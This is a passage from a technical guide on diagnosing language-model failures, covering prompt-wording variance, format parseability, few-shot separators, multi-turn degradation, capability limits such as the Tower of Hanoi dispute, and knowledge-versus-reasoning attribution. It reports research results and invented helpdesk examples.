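| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/36 | 2/9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/36 | 2/9 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/36 | 1/9 |

The total variance is 5/36 + 4/36 = 1/4, and the prompt accounts for 4/9 of it, or 44%. Yet accuracy is 50% under every wording, so someone comparing only averages would conclude that wording makes no difference.

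Real models show a similar pattern. Sadrieh tested four models and found that, on average, 54% of the variability for individual examples came from the interaction between the wording and the example. The best wording for one example was often not the best for another, so searching for a single best prompt can fix only part of the problem.

In *Brittlebench*, the prompt's share was roughly half for most of the open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. These figures are upper bounds because the team ran each prompt only once. If the model had a two-in-three chance of answering item B correctly whatever the wording, running each of the three wordings once could easily give the 1, 1, 0 in the table.

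A full decomposition has a third term for this randomness, the average of q(1 − q), where q is the probability of a correct answer to a given item under a given wording. One run per wording isn't enough to estimate q, so any randomness gets counted as prompt sensitivity. Repeated runs would separate the two. If an item is run five times under each of three wordings, 5, 5 and 0 correct answers would point to the wording, while 3, 4 and 3 would look like chance.

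A high prompt share can also come from missing knowledge. The share was over half on MMLU and GPQA. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to models having reached similar levels on these tests, which leaves robustness as the main difference between them. Guessing is another plausible explanation for GPQA, because its science questions are very hard. If a model guesses among four options, p_d is near 1/4 and the item can add up to 3/16 to the prompt term, more than the average item in the table above. It is better to diagnose unfamiliar form using only items that the model answers reliably in a plain form.

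### Answers that a program cannot read

A model may give the right answer in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognise. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured how often this happens, using 200 questions from each of seven benchmarks. Each question came in five "wrappers", templates that kept the question the same but asked for a different output format: a bare answer, a JSON object, labelled fields, labelled fields between special markers, or reasoning followed by an answer. Four models answered every version five times, giving 140,000 replies.

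The study defines two ranges for each model and benchmark. The Format Sensitivity Index is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy across the five wrappers. The Parseability Sensitivity Index is the same difference for the share of replies from which the program could extract an answer. These are the averages in percentage points:

| Model | Accuracy range | Range of readable answers |
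|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Phi-4 did worst with JSON. It began 85.3% of its replies with the marks that open a code block, which the instructions forbade. The program could read only 2.8% of the replies, so Phi-4's score of 0.7% is almost no evidence of whether it knew the answers.

Across all combinations of model, benchmark and wrapper, the correlation between accuracy and the share of readable answers was 0.825. In a regression that adjusted for all three, a 10-point increase in that share was associated with about 8 more points of accuracy. Some of this relationship is automatic, because the study counted unreadable replies as wrong. The limit of 24 tokens per reply probably made more answers unreadable, since a model can't write out much reasoning in that space and still reach its answer.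 The exact figures may therefore not apply elsewhere, but they show that a benchmark score can fall sharply for reasons unrelated to the questions.

Prompt length did not explain the differences in accuracy between wrappers. Mehta padded the wrappers to similar lengths, and the range in accuracy across them still averaged 39.1 points overall and 39.4 points in the cases where token counts matched most closely.

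Other tasks have similar problems. In *Brittlebench*, changes to words and spacing lowered Qwen3-32B's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model often copied the prompt's odd spacing into its code, so the code failed to run even when its logic was right. In the same study, Llama 3.3 70B scored 53.8% on unaltered GSM8K math problems. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) reports 91.7% for the same model on about a hundred GSM8K problems. That sample may have been easier, but a gap this large is more likely due to the prompt or the scoring than to the model's arithmetic.

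It is therefore best to score content and form separately. Suppose the helpdesk model must return JSON for 100 tickets. The program can read 60 replies, and 55 of those have the right label. Someone then reads the other 40 and finds the right label in 37 of them, usually inside a code block or after a polite sentence. The scores are:

- **Strict score:** 55% (right label in a readable reply).
- **Form score:** 60% (readable reply).
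- **Content score:** 92% (right label, readable or not).

If the model also gets 92% right when it can reply in plain words, the required format affects how it presents the result but not its judgement. A content score of 70% would suggest that producing JSON interferes with the task itself. Reading only the valid replies is not enough, because they may not be typical. For Phi-4's JSON replies, that would have meant judging the model on about 200 of 7,000 replies.

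A pure form failure is usually simple to fix. A more tolerant program can ignore the code block, or constrained decoding can block any token that would make the output invalid, though neither can correct a wrong label. Form failures matter more as people give more formatting instructions, a trend that Seegmiller and Preum saw in the WildChat prompts.

### Separators between examples

Few-shot prompts need a separator between worked examples. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 characters as separators while keeping the examples and questions the same. On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. The researchers could rank any of the three models first by changing the separator.

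A larger model was no more robust. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the gap was 29.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 40 for the 70B version. GPT-4o had the largest gap on MMLU, scoring 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". However, its average over all the separators was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the question mark's score was more than four standard deviations below average. Because the gap depends on the single worst separator and tends to grow as researchers try more characters, it is a good measure of how much accuracy a model could lose but a poor estimate of the loss an ordinary user would see.

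Part of the problem may be that the prompt doesn't explain what the separator is for. When the researchers named the character in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B gained 14.2 points on MMLU. Line breaks and exclamation marks worked well without an explanation. In a task that required looking something up in the examples, the model attended more to the relevant tokens when the separator was a good one, so the character seems to affect how well the model uses its examples.

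A tester can easily check for this by replacing the separator with a line break, naming it in the prompt and seeing whether accuracy recovers. The tester can also run the task zero-shot. If the model does better without examples, their layout may be causing the failure.

### Multiple choice, true or false, or a free answer

Changing the answer type alters a question more than adding a typo does. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false statements, fill-in-the-blank questions and open questions. Every version had three paraphrases, and a model counted as solving a version if it got at least two of them right.

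GLM4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, solved 76.7% of test items in at least one form but only 12.1% in all four. It solved 62.6% of the items as true-or-false questions, 47.7% as multiple-choice questions, 26.6% as open questions and 24.8% as fill-in-the-blank questions.

Guessing accounts for some of this apparently extreme sensitivity to form. A model that guesses independently each time has an even chance of getting at least two out of three right on a true-or-false version, so it would solve half of them. It would solve 15.6% of the multiple-choice versions, which have four options. It would therefore solve about 58% of items in at least one form. A model can also fail only the open version because it has trouble retrieving the answer, as happened with Calderon and colleagues' reversed questions. In addition, human checkers judged that about 8% of the rewrites did not preserve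 the original answer.

The training experiment avoids most of these objections because it tests different training sets on the same questions. The researchers fine-tuned GLM4-9B in several ways:

| Training | Solved in at least one form | Solved in all four forms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 12.1% |
| All items in all four forms | 92.2% | 19.6% |
| 30% of items, chosen for inconsistent results, in all four forms | 90.2% | 17.8% |
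| Multiple choice only, same amount of data as the row above | 81.6% | 12.1% |

Extra multiple-choice training improved multiple-choice accuracy but not consistency. Consistency improved when the training items varied in form, and most of the gain came from rewriting less than a third of the items. Results for Llama 3.1 8B were similar, with the share of items solved in all four forms rising from 6.7% to 13.4% after full training.

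Training on several wordings of an instruction has been less successful at making individual answers stable. In Sadrieh's experiments, it gave the highest accuracy but didn't reliably reduce variation across wordings for a given example. One likely reason is that different wordings produce conflicting changes to the model. For 57% of the trainable parameters, at least two wordings pushed the value in opposite directions, and averaging the changes cancelled about a fifth of the total. Two methods that resolve these conflicts before updating the model nearly halved the variation in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy.

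### One task spread over several turns

People often explain what they want bit by bit. Laban and Hayashi simulated this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one example, a user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user says that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60 and, finally, that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last message will sensibly say three hours. Melting reduces Jay's net output to 12 an hour, so the model then has to change its answer to five hours.

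The study covered 600 instructions in six tasks, including programming, database queries and arithmetic. Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each of three forms: the complete instruction, a list of its rephrased pieces in one message, and the same pieces given one per turn. Models scored 95.1% as high with the list as with the complete instruction, but spreading the pieces over turns lowered performance by 39% on average. The rephrasing can't explain much of this loss, since the list was rephrased in the same way.

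The models mainly became less reliable. Scores in their best runs fell by 16%, while the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. Models often proposed a full answer too early, filled in missing details with assumptions, and then kept relying on that answer after new information contradicted it. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

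Restating all the pieces in a final message helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 90.9% with the list, 59.1% over several turns and 76.6% over several turns with the final restatement. That final message contained everything in the list, so the remaining 14-point gap must come from the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong attempts.

Newer models still have the problem. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, adapted 414 of these tasks and tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Average accuracy was 91.7% with the complete request in one message and 55.4% over several turns. The loss depended heavily on the task:

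| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna, one message | GPT-5.6 Luna, several turns | Claude Sonnet 5, one message | Claude Sonnet 5, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 96% | 93% | 97% | 88% |
| Arithmetic | 95% | 77% | 95% | 65% |
| Tool use | 87% | 41% | 95% | 51% |
| Database queries | 94% | 43% | 94% | 42% |

Programming performance has clearly improved. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o's programming score fell from 88.4% to 61.3%. The database results are harder to interpret because five of the eight models, ranging from an open model with 26 billion parameters to Claude Sonnet 5, scored either 42% or 43% over several turns. Such different models are unlikely to have the same limit, so something in the test may be capping the score. The totals also aren't directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues graded only the final reply, whereas the 2025 study stopped a conversation as soon as the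 model got the answer right.

In the same experiment, accuracy over several turns fell by a further 8.1 points when the user proposed a change and then rejected it, even though the task stayed the same. Two harmless clarifying questions lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. A rejected proposal also lowered accuracy by 7.5 points when everything was in a single message, so this part of the loss doesn't depend on having multiple turns. The errors often contained the rejected details, which suggests that models have trouble separating what the user mentioned from what the user still wants.

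When a system uses search, splitting a request across several messages can also leave the model without the knowledge it needs. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) split 750 questions that each require several facts, and tested ten models with and without retrieval. Splitting the questions lowered answer quality by 17% without retrieval. With retrieval, quality fell by 11.7% if each search used all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% if it used only the latest one. In some systems, the rephrased pieces made poor search queries, so the model never received the right documents. In others, the model received the documents but failed to combine them.

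The direct test of whether a model is failing because the request is spread over several turns is to put everything the user still wants in one message and send it in a new conversation. If the model then succeeds consistently, it already had the necessary knowledge and ability. Sending the same message at the end of the old conversation is a weaker test because the earlier attempts can still interfere.

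### What improves with better models and training

Larger models from the same family are usually more consistent across answer types. Before any special training, GLM4-32B solved 26.0% of items in all four forms, more than the 9-billion-parameter version solved after training on every form. Training raised the larger model's figure to 31.1%. In *Brittlebench*, padding did little harm to the two commercial models, and most models handled paraphrases well.

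Model size doesn't fully explain how well a model follows an output schema. In Mehta's study, changing the wrapper had almost no effect on the largest model, but Phi-4 was far more sensitive than Mistral-7B, which has half as many parameters. In such cases, constrained decoding may help more than a larger model.

Typos and irregular spacing still hurt models of every size tested, and reasoning helps only slightly. Three of the most harmful changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 2.4 points when it wrote out its reasoning and 2.8 points when it didn't. The 70B Llama model was no less sensitive to separators than the 8B model, though results could differ for models released since 2025.

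Conversations are the most serious remaining weakness outside programming, but training can reduce it. Chen and colleagues trained each of four smaller models to give the same answers to a full conversation as its original version gave to the equivalent single message. This raised average accuracy by 10.8 points. Most benchmarks put the whole task in one message, so if a current model passes its benchmarks but fails in use, the number of turns is a good feature to test early.

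## Testing whether the task exceeds the model's ability

If a model has the facts and understands the form of a request but still fails, the task may be too hard for it. The usual sign is that accuracy falls as problems get longer or combine more operations. The cause may be a training gap, meaning that the model has not trained on problems of that length or combination. It may also be a hard limit, meaning that the model's architecture or available computation would prevent it from solving them whatever it trained on and however someone posed them.

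### Training gaps and hard limits

A training gap is a distribution shift because the inputs the model receives in use are rare or absent in its training data. Adding them to the training data should help.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle can exceed a hard limit on a model's output. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. At about ten tokens per move, a model that can write 64,000 tokens cannot list them all, no matter how many solved 20-disk puzzles its training data contained.

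The argument against calling this a distribution shift is that the model would fail just as badly if the distributions in training and use were identical, so the difference between them does not explain the failure. Similarly, people would not call it distribution shift when an eight-digit calculator can't handle a nine-digit number.

The practical argument for it is that if the helpdesk approved its model on short requests and customers start sending long ones, accuracy drops because the mix of inputs changed, regardless of why the model fails on them. Both arguments are sound, but they use different references, so a hard limit can produce a shift relative to the approval test without any shift relative to the training data. The definition of capability-limit shift covers both situations because it requires only that more inputs now lie beyond what the model can do. More training may close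 a gap, but a hard limit calls for smaller tasks, more computation or an outside tool.

It is often unclear whether a real model fails because the task exceeds its ability or because of a gap in its training. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes "fundamental" failures, which usually come from the architecture, from failures in particular domains and from unstable performance under small changes. One fundamental failure is limited working memory, which causes errors when a task requires the model to keep track of too much at once. But the studies the paper cites attribute such failures both to how the model spreads its attention over complex inputs and to training it to predict the next token, so calling a failure fundamental doesn't rule out a training gap. Experiments that control the training data provide better evidence.

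### Letter puzzles with known training data

Zhao and colleagues ran such experiments to test their hypothesis that written-out reasoning fails when problems differ from the training data. Their puzzles use two operations on strings of letters. "Rotate" replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem gives a string and a list of operations, and the model writes the intermediate string and then the answer. The models trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters.

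On familiar combinations of operations, the models got everything right. On new combinations they almost never got both the steps and the answer right:

| Trained on | Tested on | Correct steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift | Shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |

In the first row, the models performed the first shift correctly and then went wrong, apparently by following a familiar combination. In another example, a model trained only on rotate–shift had to rotate HUSP twice, which gives HUSP again. It rotated once to get UHFC, then shifted that to HFCU, as in its training.

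The second row shows why grading only final answers can be misleading. Rotating and shifting give the same result in either order, so a model that always uses the order it trained on gets the right answer even when its steps are wrong.

These failures look like gaps in training. A model quickly learned an unseen combination of operations after fine-tuning on data in which that combination made up only about 0.015% of the total. A model that could not do the operations would probably not have learned the combination from so little data.

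The length experiments support the same reading. Models trained only on four-letter strings got none of the two-, three-, five- or six-letter strings right. Given IGLLQ to rotate and shift, one model answered TYYV instead of TYYDV. Edit distance here is the number of letters one must insert, delete or replace to correct an answer, divided by the string's length. It averaged 0.20 for five-letter strings and 0.33 for six-letter ones, almost exactly the lowest values a four-letter answer can have (1/5 and 2/6). So apart from fixing the length at four, the models seem to have applied the operations correctly.

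This also weakens one argument for the hypothesis. Zhao and colleagues point out that performance declined steadily as strings got further from the training length. Edit distance and a similar measure of overlap did worsen steadily, but the share of fully correct answers dropped from 100% to zero at the first change in length. If every answer has four letters, its edit distance must grow as the correct length moves away from four.

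They model the error rate at length L as

ε(L) = ε₀ + (1 − ε₀) · (1 − exp(−(L − L_train)² / (2σ²)))

where ε₀ is the error rate at the training length and σ determines how quickly errors increase. They describe the formula as an assumption suggested by the data, not something they derived rigorously. It is symmetrical, so it predicts that problems shorter than those in training are as hard as longer ones. If difficulty were the only cause, shorter problems would be easier.

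### Failing at one step after learning two

The number of steps provides a test of this prediction. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two ordinary language models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, on two-step problems and tested them on one, two and three steps:

| Steps in the problem | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-14B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 0.26% |

Difficulty alone can't explain the first row. A one-step problem requires one operation of a kind the model already performs twice in every two-step problem. In one example from the study, a model trained on rotating twice had to rotate AABD once. The correct answer was NNOQ, but the model wrote a string of extra letters and then answered AABD, the result of rotating twice.

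The prompt's format may also have changed along with the number of steps. In the published examples, a two-step prompt ends with a marker that opens the reasoning, while a one-step prompt ends with a marker that introduces the answer. Some of the failure may therefore be due to the unfamiliar format.

There are also good reasons not to generalise from these results to ordinary use. Fine-tuning ran for 24,000 updates of 128 examples each, about 3 million in total, and in this experiment every example had two steps. Such data fit the rule "carry out every listed operation" and the rule "always carry out two operations" equally well. Before fine-tuning, the models answered randomly because they had no way to know what the operation symbols meant. The zeros therefore come from models trained intensively on a single pattern. An ordinary pretraining corpus contains problems with many numbers of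 steps, and in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, training on more varied text lengths helped with small changes in length.

Two of the other tests do not measure what their names suggest. Some "task" tests used an operation whose symbol never appeared in training. The model had no way to learn the symbol's meaning from the training data, so the failure resembles a missing fact more than a failure to reason. The "format" tests inserted, deleted or replaced tokens at random. With 5% noise, accuracy fell from 100% to 32% for Llama and 10% for Qwen. But deleting a token can remove an operation from the list, which changes the problem as well as its format.

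Zhao and colleagues conclude that written-out reasoning is sophisticated pattern matching rather than genuine logical inference. This claim is much broader than their evidence supports, because the puzzles are artificial, as they acknowledge, and the training was very narrow. The one-step result is still useful for diagnosis. A model that fails on long problems should also be tested on unusually short ones, since failing on both suggests a training gap.

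### Adding clauses to arithmetic problems

*Shattered Compositionality* includes an extended GSM8K test that avoids narrow training by using existing models. All ten models became less accurate as problems gained up to six extra clauses.

The clauses can change more than the number of steps. One original question gives Seattle 20 sheep, Charleston four times as many and Toulouse twice as many as Charleston, for a total of 260. The version with six extra clauses has a chain of nine owners, each with a multiple of the next one's flock, for a total of 327,720. A model that fails on the longer question may have trouble with the number of steps or with large numbers. An early mistake also carries through the rest of the chain. Other templates better isolate the effect of adding steps. In one, a clause adds a few more boxes of crayons, so the numbers stay small and a mistake about one colour doesn't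 affect the others.

The errors include adding 4+3+2+1+5+3+4+6 to get 32 instead of 28, counting a 48 twice in a list of nine numbers, and leaving 100 kg of guavas out of a total. *Shattered Compositionality* compares the repeated and missing items with the mistakes of small models trained for the study to sort numbers. Those models sometimes spliced the digits of two inputs together, in 6.6% of cases when two pairs of digits suggested opposite orders and in 3.6% when the pairs agreed. The similarity is only weak evidence of a shared cause, because people adding up nine numbers also skip one or count one twice.

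Some decline in accuracy is inevitable when a problem has more steps that can go wrong. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) shows how to allow for this. It joins two GSM8K questions so that the answer to the first is a number in the second. If a model answers a share S₁ of the first questions and S₂ of the second correctly, its expected accuracy on the joined questions is S₁ · S₂. A model with 90% on each should get 81%. If it gets only 60%, something about combining the questions accounts for the 21-point gap. Cheaper models that did about as well as others on the ordinary questions declined significantly on the joined ones.

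The same reasoning applies to longer problems. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, should solve about 97% of three-step problems and 91% of nine-step ones, so the added steps alone would explain a fall of six points. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) also found that accuracy fell and became more variable as clauses were added. Part of the extra variability follows from the lower accuracy, because scores vary more when a model is right 70% of the time than when it is right 98% of the time.

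None of these tests controls the training data, so they can't separate a training gap from a hard limit.

### Learning an unfamiliar function from a prompt

A user may also ask a model to work out a rule from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between recognising a function already learned in pretraining and learning a new one from the examples.

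Most of the evidence on new functions comes from small models that researchers train on numbers instead of text. Each training sequence has the form x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on, where f is a function drawn from some class, such as all linear functions. The model has to predict the next value of f. At test time it gets examples of a function it has never seen.

The results depend on whether "never seen" refers to a single function or a whole class of functions. Mao and colleagues report experiments by Garg and colleagues in which models learned new linear functions, decision trees and small neural networks from examples, as long as they had trained on other functions of the same class. For example, a model that has trained on many straight lines can work out a line with a new slope. In experiments by Yadlowsky and colleagues, models failed when the function belonged to a class absent from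 training. They used whichever familiar class fitted the examples best, so a model might fit a straight line to points from a wave.

The variety of the training data also matters within a class of functions. Raventós and colleagues found that a model trained on a small set of linear functions chose among those functions. With a large enough set, it behaved like least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, so it could handle new functions.

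These results suggest that the failures came from a gap in training rather than a hard limit on the models' ability, at least for these functions, because the same general architecture learned each class when that class was in the training data. But most of these models had fewer than six layers, and the largest was about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, so the results may not hold for much larger models trained on text.

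Mao and colleagues cite experiments that gave full-sized language models prompts with wrongly labeled examples. On easier tasks the wrong labels lowered accuracy, which suggests that the models were learning from the examples. On harder tasks accuracy barely changed, so the models were probably relying on what they already knew. If adding worked examples to a prompt fixes a failure, the task was within the model's ability, but a failure that persists doesn't show that the task was beyond it, because the model may have made little use of the examples.

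### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known claim of a limit on reasoning models came from researchers at Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** the disk puzzle described above, with 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks.
- **Checker Jumping:** n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
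- **River Crossing:** n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is present.
- **Blocks World:** the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given arrangement.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with similar models that did not reason at length, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. It allowed up to 64,000 tokens and analysed 25 attempts per puzzle size. On small puzzles, the models without extended thinking did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero.

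Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models started to use fewer thinking tokens as the puzzles grew, although they had plenty left. Giving them an explicit algorithm didn't help. The researchers concluded that these models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning.

Objections followed within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment written mostly by the model Claude Opus, made three main points, the clearest of which concerned River Crossing. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the test counted failure to solve those versions as a model's error. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) agrees that the original experiments included impossible puzzles. It states that the puzzle can be solved only if the boat holds at least four people or there are at most 2k − 1 pairs,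 where k is the boat's capacity. This objection is correct, but it doesn't affect the other three puzzles.

Lawsen's point about output limits is weaker. At ten tokens per move, the limit leaves room for a 12-disk solution (about 41,000 tokens) but not a 13-disk one (about 82,000). But most models had collapsed before nine disks, as Lawsen acknowledges. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no model ran out. It concludes that token limits were not the main constraint.

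Lawsen suggests instead that models chose to stop early, and cites outputs in which a model wrote that it would leave out the remaining moves to keep the answer short. Stopping early would explain the falling number of thinking tokens, but it is unclear how often it happened. Shojaee and colleagues removed replies that didn't follow the requested format, which should have excluded replies without a list of moves, though perhaps not those with a shortened list.

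For the third point, Lawsen asked several models to write a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, which takes 32,767 moves. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. The models could have memorised the program, since it is a standard textbook exercise. The result shows that they could state the method, but it doesn't show that they could carry it out move by move. The collapse was also not a hard limit in the strict sense, because the models could solve the same puzzle when Lawsen changed the form of the answer.

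A simpler explanation may cover much of the Tower of Hanoi result. If each token is correct with probability p and the model never fixes a mistake, a solution of T tokens is entirely correct with probability p^T. Lawsen uses this formula to show how harsh the grading is. Applied to different numbers of disks, it gives:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Success if p = 99.9% | Success if p = 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
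| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.004% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically 0% | 2% |

Even if a model is equally reliable at every token, its accuracy appears to collapse when a few disks are added, because each disk doubles the length of the solution. A sharp drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model's reasoning suddenly broke down. However, models can notice and correct mistakes, so accuracy might fall less steeply in practice, and constant reliability doesn't explain why the models thought less about larger puzzles.

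Solution length also grows with puzzle size at a different rate for each type of puzzle. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) calculates that the number of moves doubles with each disk in the Tower of Hanoi, grows with the square of the number of checkers, and grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks. The number of moves is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Lawsen notes that each Tower of Hanoi move is easy to work out, while a Blocks World player has many possible moves to consider. The Blocks World instructions also required the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than a valid one, although the grading accepted any valid solution.

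Despite the dispute, the experiments support a narrower finding, that several reasoning models from early 2025 could not reliably write out long solutions even when they had enough room and were given the method. The experiments didn't establish whether more training on long solutions would have helped. The problem sizes at which those models failed also don't indicate where current models would fail.

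### Drawing a success curve

A better test for a capability limit measures how success changes with difficulty:

1. Check that the model has the facts and can handle the form on an easy version of the task.
2. Choose one difficulty factor, such as the number of items to add up. Keep everything else the same, including the size of the numbers and the form of the answer.
3. Generate new problems at each level, including levels below the one where the model fails. Use a program to confirm that each problem has a solution and to grade the replies.
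4. Plot the success rate at each level beside the rate expected from independent errors.
5. Repeat the test with more reasoning, and separately with more attempts per problem.
6. Let the model write a program or use a tool, if it could do so in practice.
7. Record the whole curve with the model's name, the date and the settings.

Using several wordings at each level helps distinguish difficulty from sensitivity to wording, which the variance split in the previous section measures.

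The number of problems matters most near zero. If all 25 attempts at a level fail, as some did in Shojaee and colleagues' experiments, the true success rate could still be as high as 11%. (A model with that rate would fail 25 times in a row about 5% of the time.)

Sampling more attempts can show whether the model succeeds occasionally or never, as in the sampling test for missing facts. Occasional success is only useful in practice if there is a way to identify the correct answer.

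Suppose the helpdesk's model has to add up the minutes of downtime listed in a ticket to calculate a refund, and it often gets long tickets wrong. A tester generates 500 tickets of each length with one- or two-digit times. The numbers are again invented:

| Outages in the ticket | Expected from independent errors | Answering directly | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 5 | 95% | 94% | 96% |
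| 10 | 90% | 84% | 90% |
| 20 | 82% | 46% | 82% |
| 40 | 67% | 4% | 66% |

The expected column assumes that the model handles each outage correctly 99% of the time, which fits the result for two outages. With reasoning, the model's results stay close to the expected values, so a 1% error rate per outage is enough to explain its mistakes. Without reasoning, it does much worse than expected from 20 outages onwards, so the limited computation available before the answer is evidently part of the problem. The obvious first fix is to turn reasoning on, though a calculator would be better still for tickets with 40 outages.

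The number of outages this model can handle depends on the accuracy required. With reasoning, the limit is 10 outages at 90% accuracy and more than 40 at 50%. Reporting the accuracy curve lets readers apply their own threshold.

The tester can't tell from the curve alone whether a training gap or a hard limit is responsible. If the tester can fine-tune the model, the most direct check is to train it on a few long tickets and test it on others. Rapid improvement, as in the letter puzzles, points to a training gap. If the model doesn't improve, the result is harder to interpret, because the training may have been too short or the examples unsuitable. Failure on tickets with a single outage would also suggest a training gap.

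### Why a limit needs a date

A limit measured on one model may not hold for later models. Song and colleagues give the example of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, feel or intend. GPT-3 largely failed tests of this ability, while GPT-4o and o1-mini could solve many of the standard ones.

The standard tests overstate the progress, because simple changes to the problems could still make the newer models fail. A tester who repeats an old test on a new model should therefore include new versions of the problems.

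GPT-3's failures were limits of GPT-3, but it would have been wrong to conclude that language models in general had the same limits.

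## Separating the causes by changing one thing at a time

Suppose a premium customer asks a helpdesk model how much they are owed for outages of 20, 30 and 50 minutes. Premium customers get €3 a minute and standard customers €1.50, so the correct answer is €300, but the model replies €150. It may have used the standard rate for all 100 minutes because it never learned the premium rate. It may have applied the right rate to only the last outage because the customer pasted in the other two as a log, which the model misread. Or it may have read all three correctly and added them up wrong. These mistakes could each produce €150, so the answer alone doesn't show which one the model made.

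The tester can instead repeat the failed request with one thing changed. The tester might state the premium rate in one version, rewrite the log as a plain list in another, and ask for the total minutes before the refund in a third. If stating the rate is the only change that produces €300, the model probably lacked the rate. This method starts from particular failures, whereas the separate tests for knowledge, form and ability measure how a model handles a type of question in general.

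The tester also has to repeat the request unchanged, because some failures will come out right on a second attempt by chance.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

Dou, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *FinEval-KR*, automated part of this for finance. Their dataset has 9,782 questions in Chinese, which OpenAI's o1 wrote from nine textbooks. The procedure has three stages:

1. The model answers a question. A second model, the judge, compares the answer with a reference solution, finds the first wrong step and lists the knowledge needed to correct it.
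2. If the answer was wrong, the model gets the question again with that knowledge as a tip.
3. The judge compares the two attempts. If the second is right, or goes wrong at a later step, the failure counts as a lack of knowledge. If it goes wrong at the same step, it counts as a lack of reasoning ability.

Finance experts who reviewed the judge's output rated 93% of these attributions correct.

The study defines a reasoning score as the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions that were not knowledge failures. GPT-4o had an accuracy of 68.5% and a reasoning score of 80.7%, which implies that about 15 of every 100 questions were knowledge failures and about 16 were reasoning failures.

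Dou and colleagues tested 18 models and concluded that reasoning ability now limits the best ones more than knowledge does. They based this partly on a strong correlation between the reasoning score and accuracy, but some of that correlation is automatic because the number of correct answers is the numerator of the reasoning score.

The procedure probably also counts too many failures as missing knowledge, because the judge writes each tip in response to the model's own mistake. In the published example, a model used an annual interest rate of 6% to calculate a monthly payment, and the judge's tip was that this calculation requires the monthly rate. A model that knew this but slipped would also correct its answer after seeing the tip. The study also reports no rerun without the tip, although the models ran with a good deal of randomness, so some may have corrected their answers by chance.

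Faulty questions could push the count in the other direction. A sample check put the dataset's accuracy above 90%, and DeepSeek-R1 got 87% of the questions right, so wrong reference answers could account for a substantial part of its failures. No tip would fix those, and many would be counted as reasoning failures.

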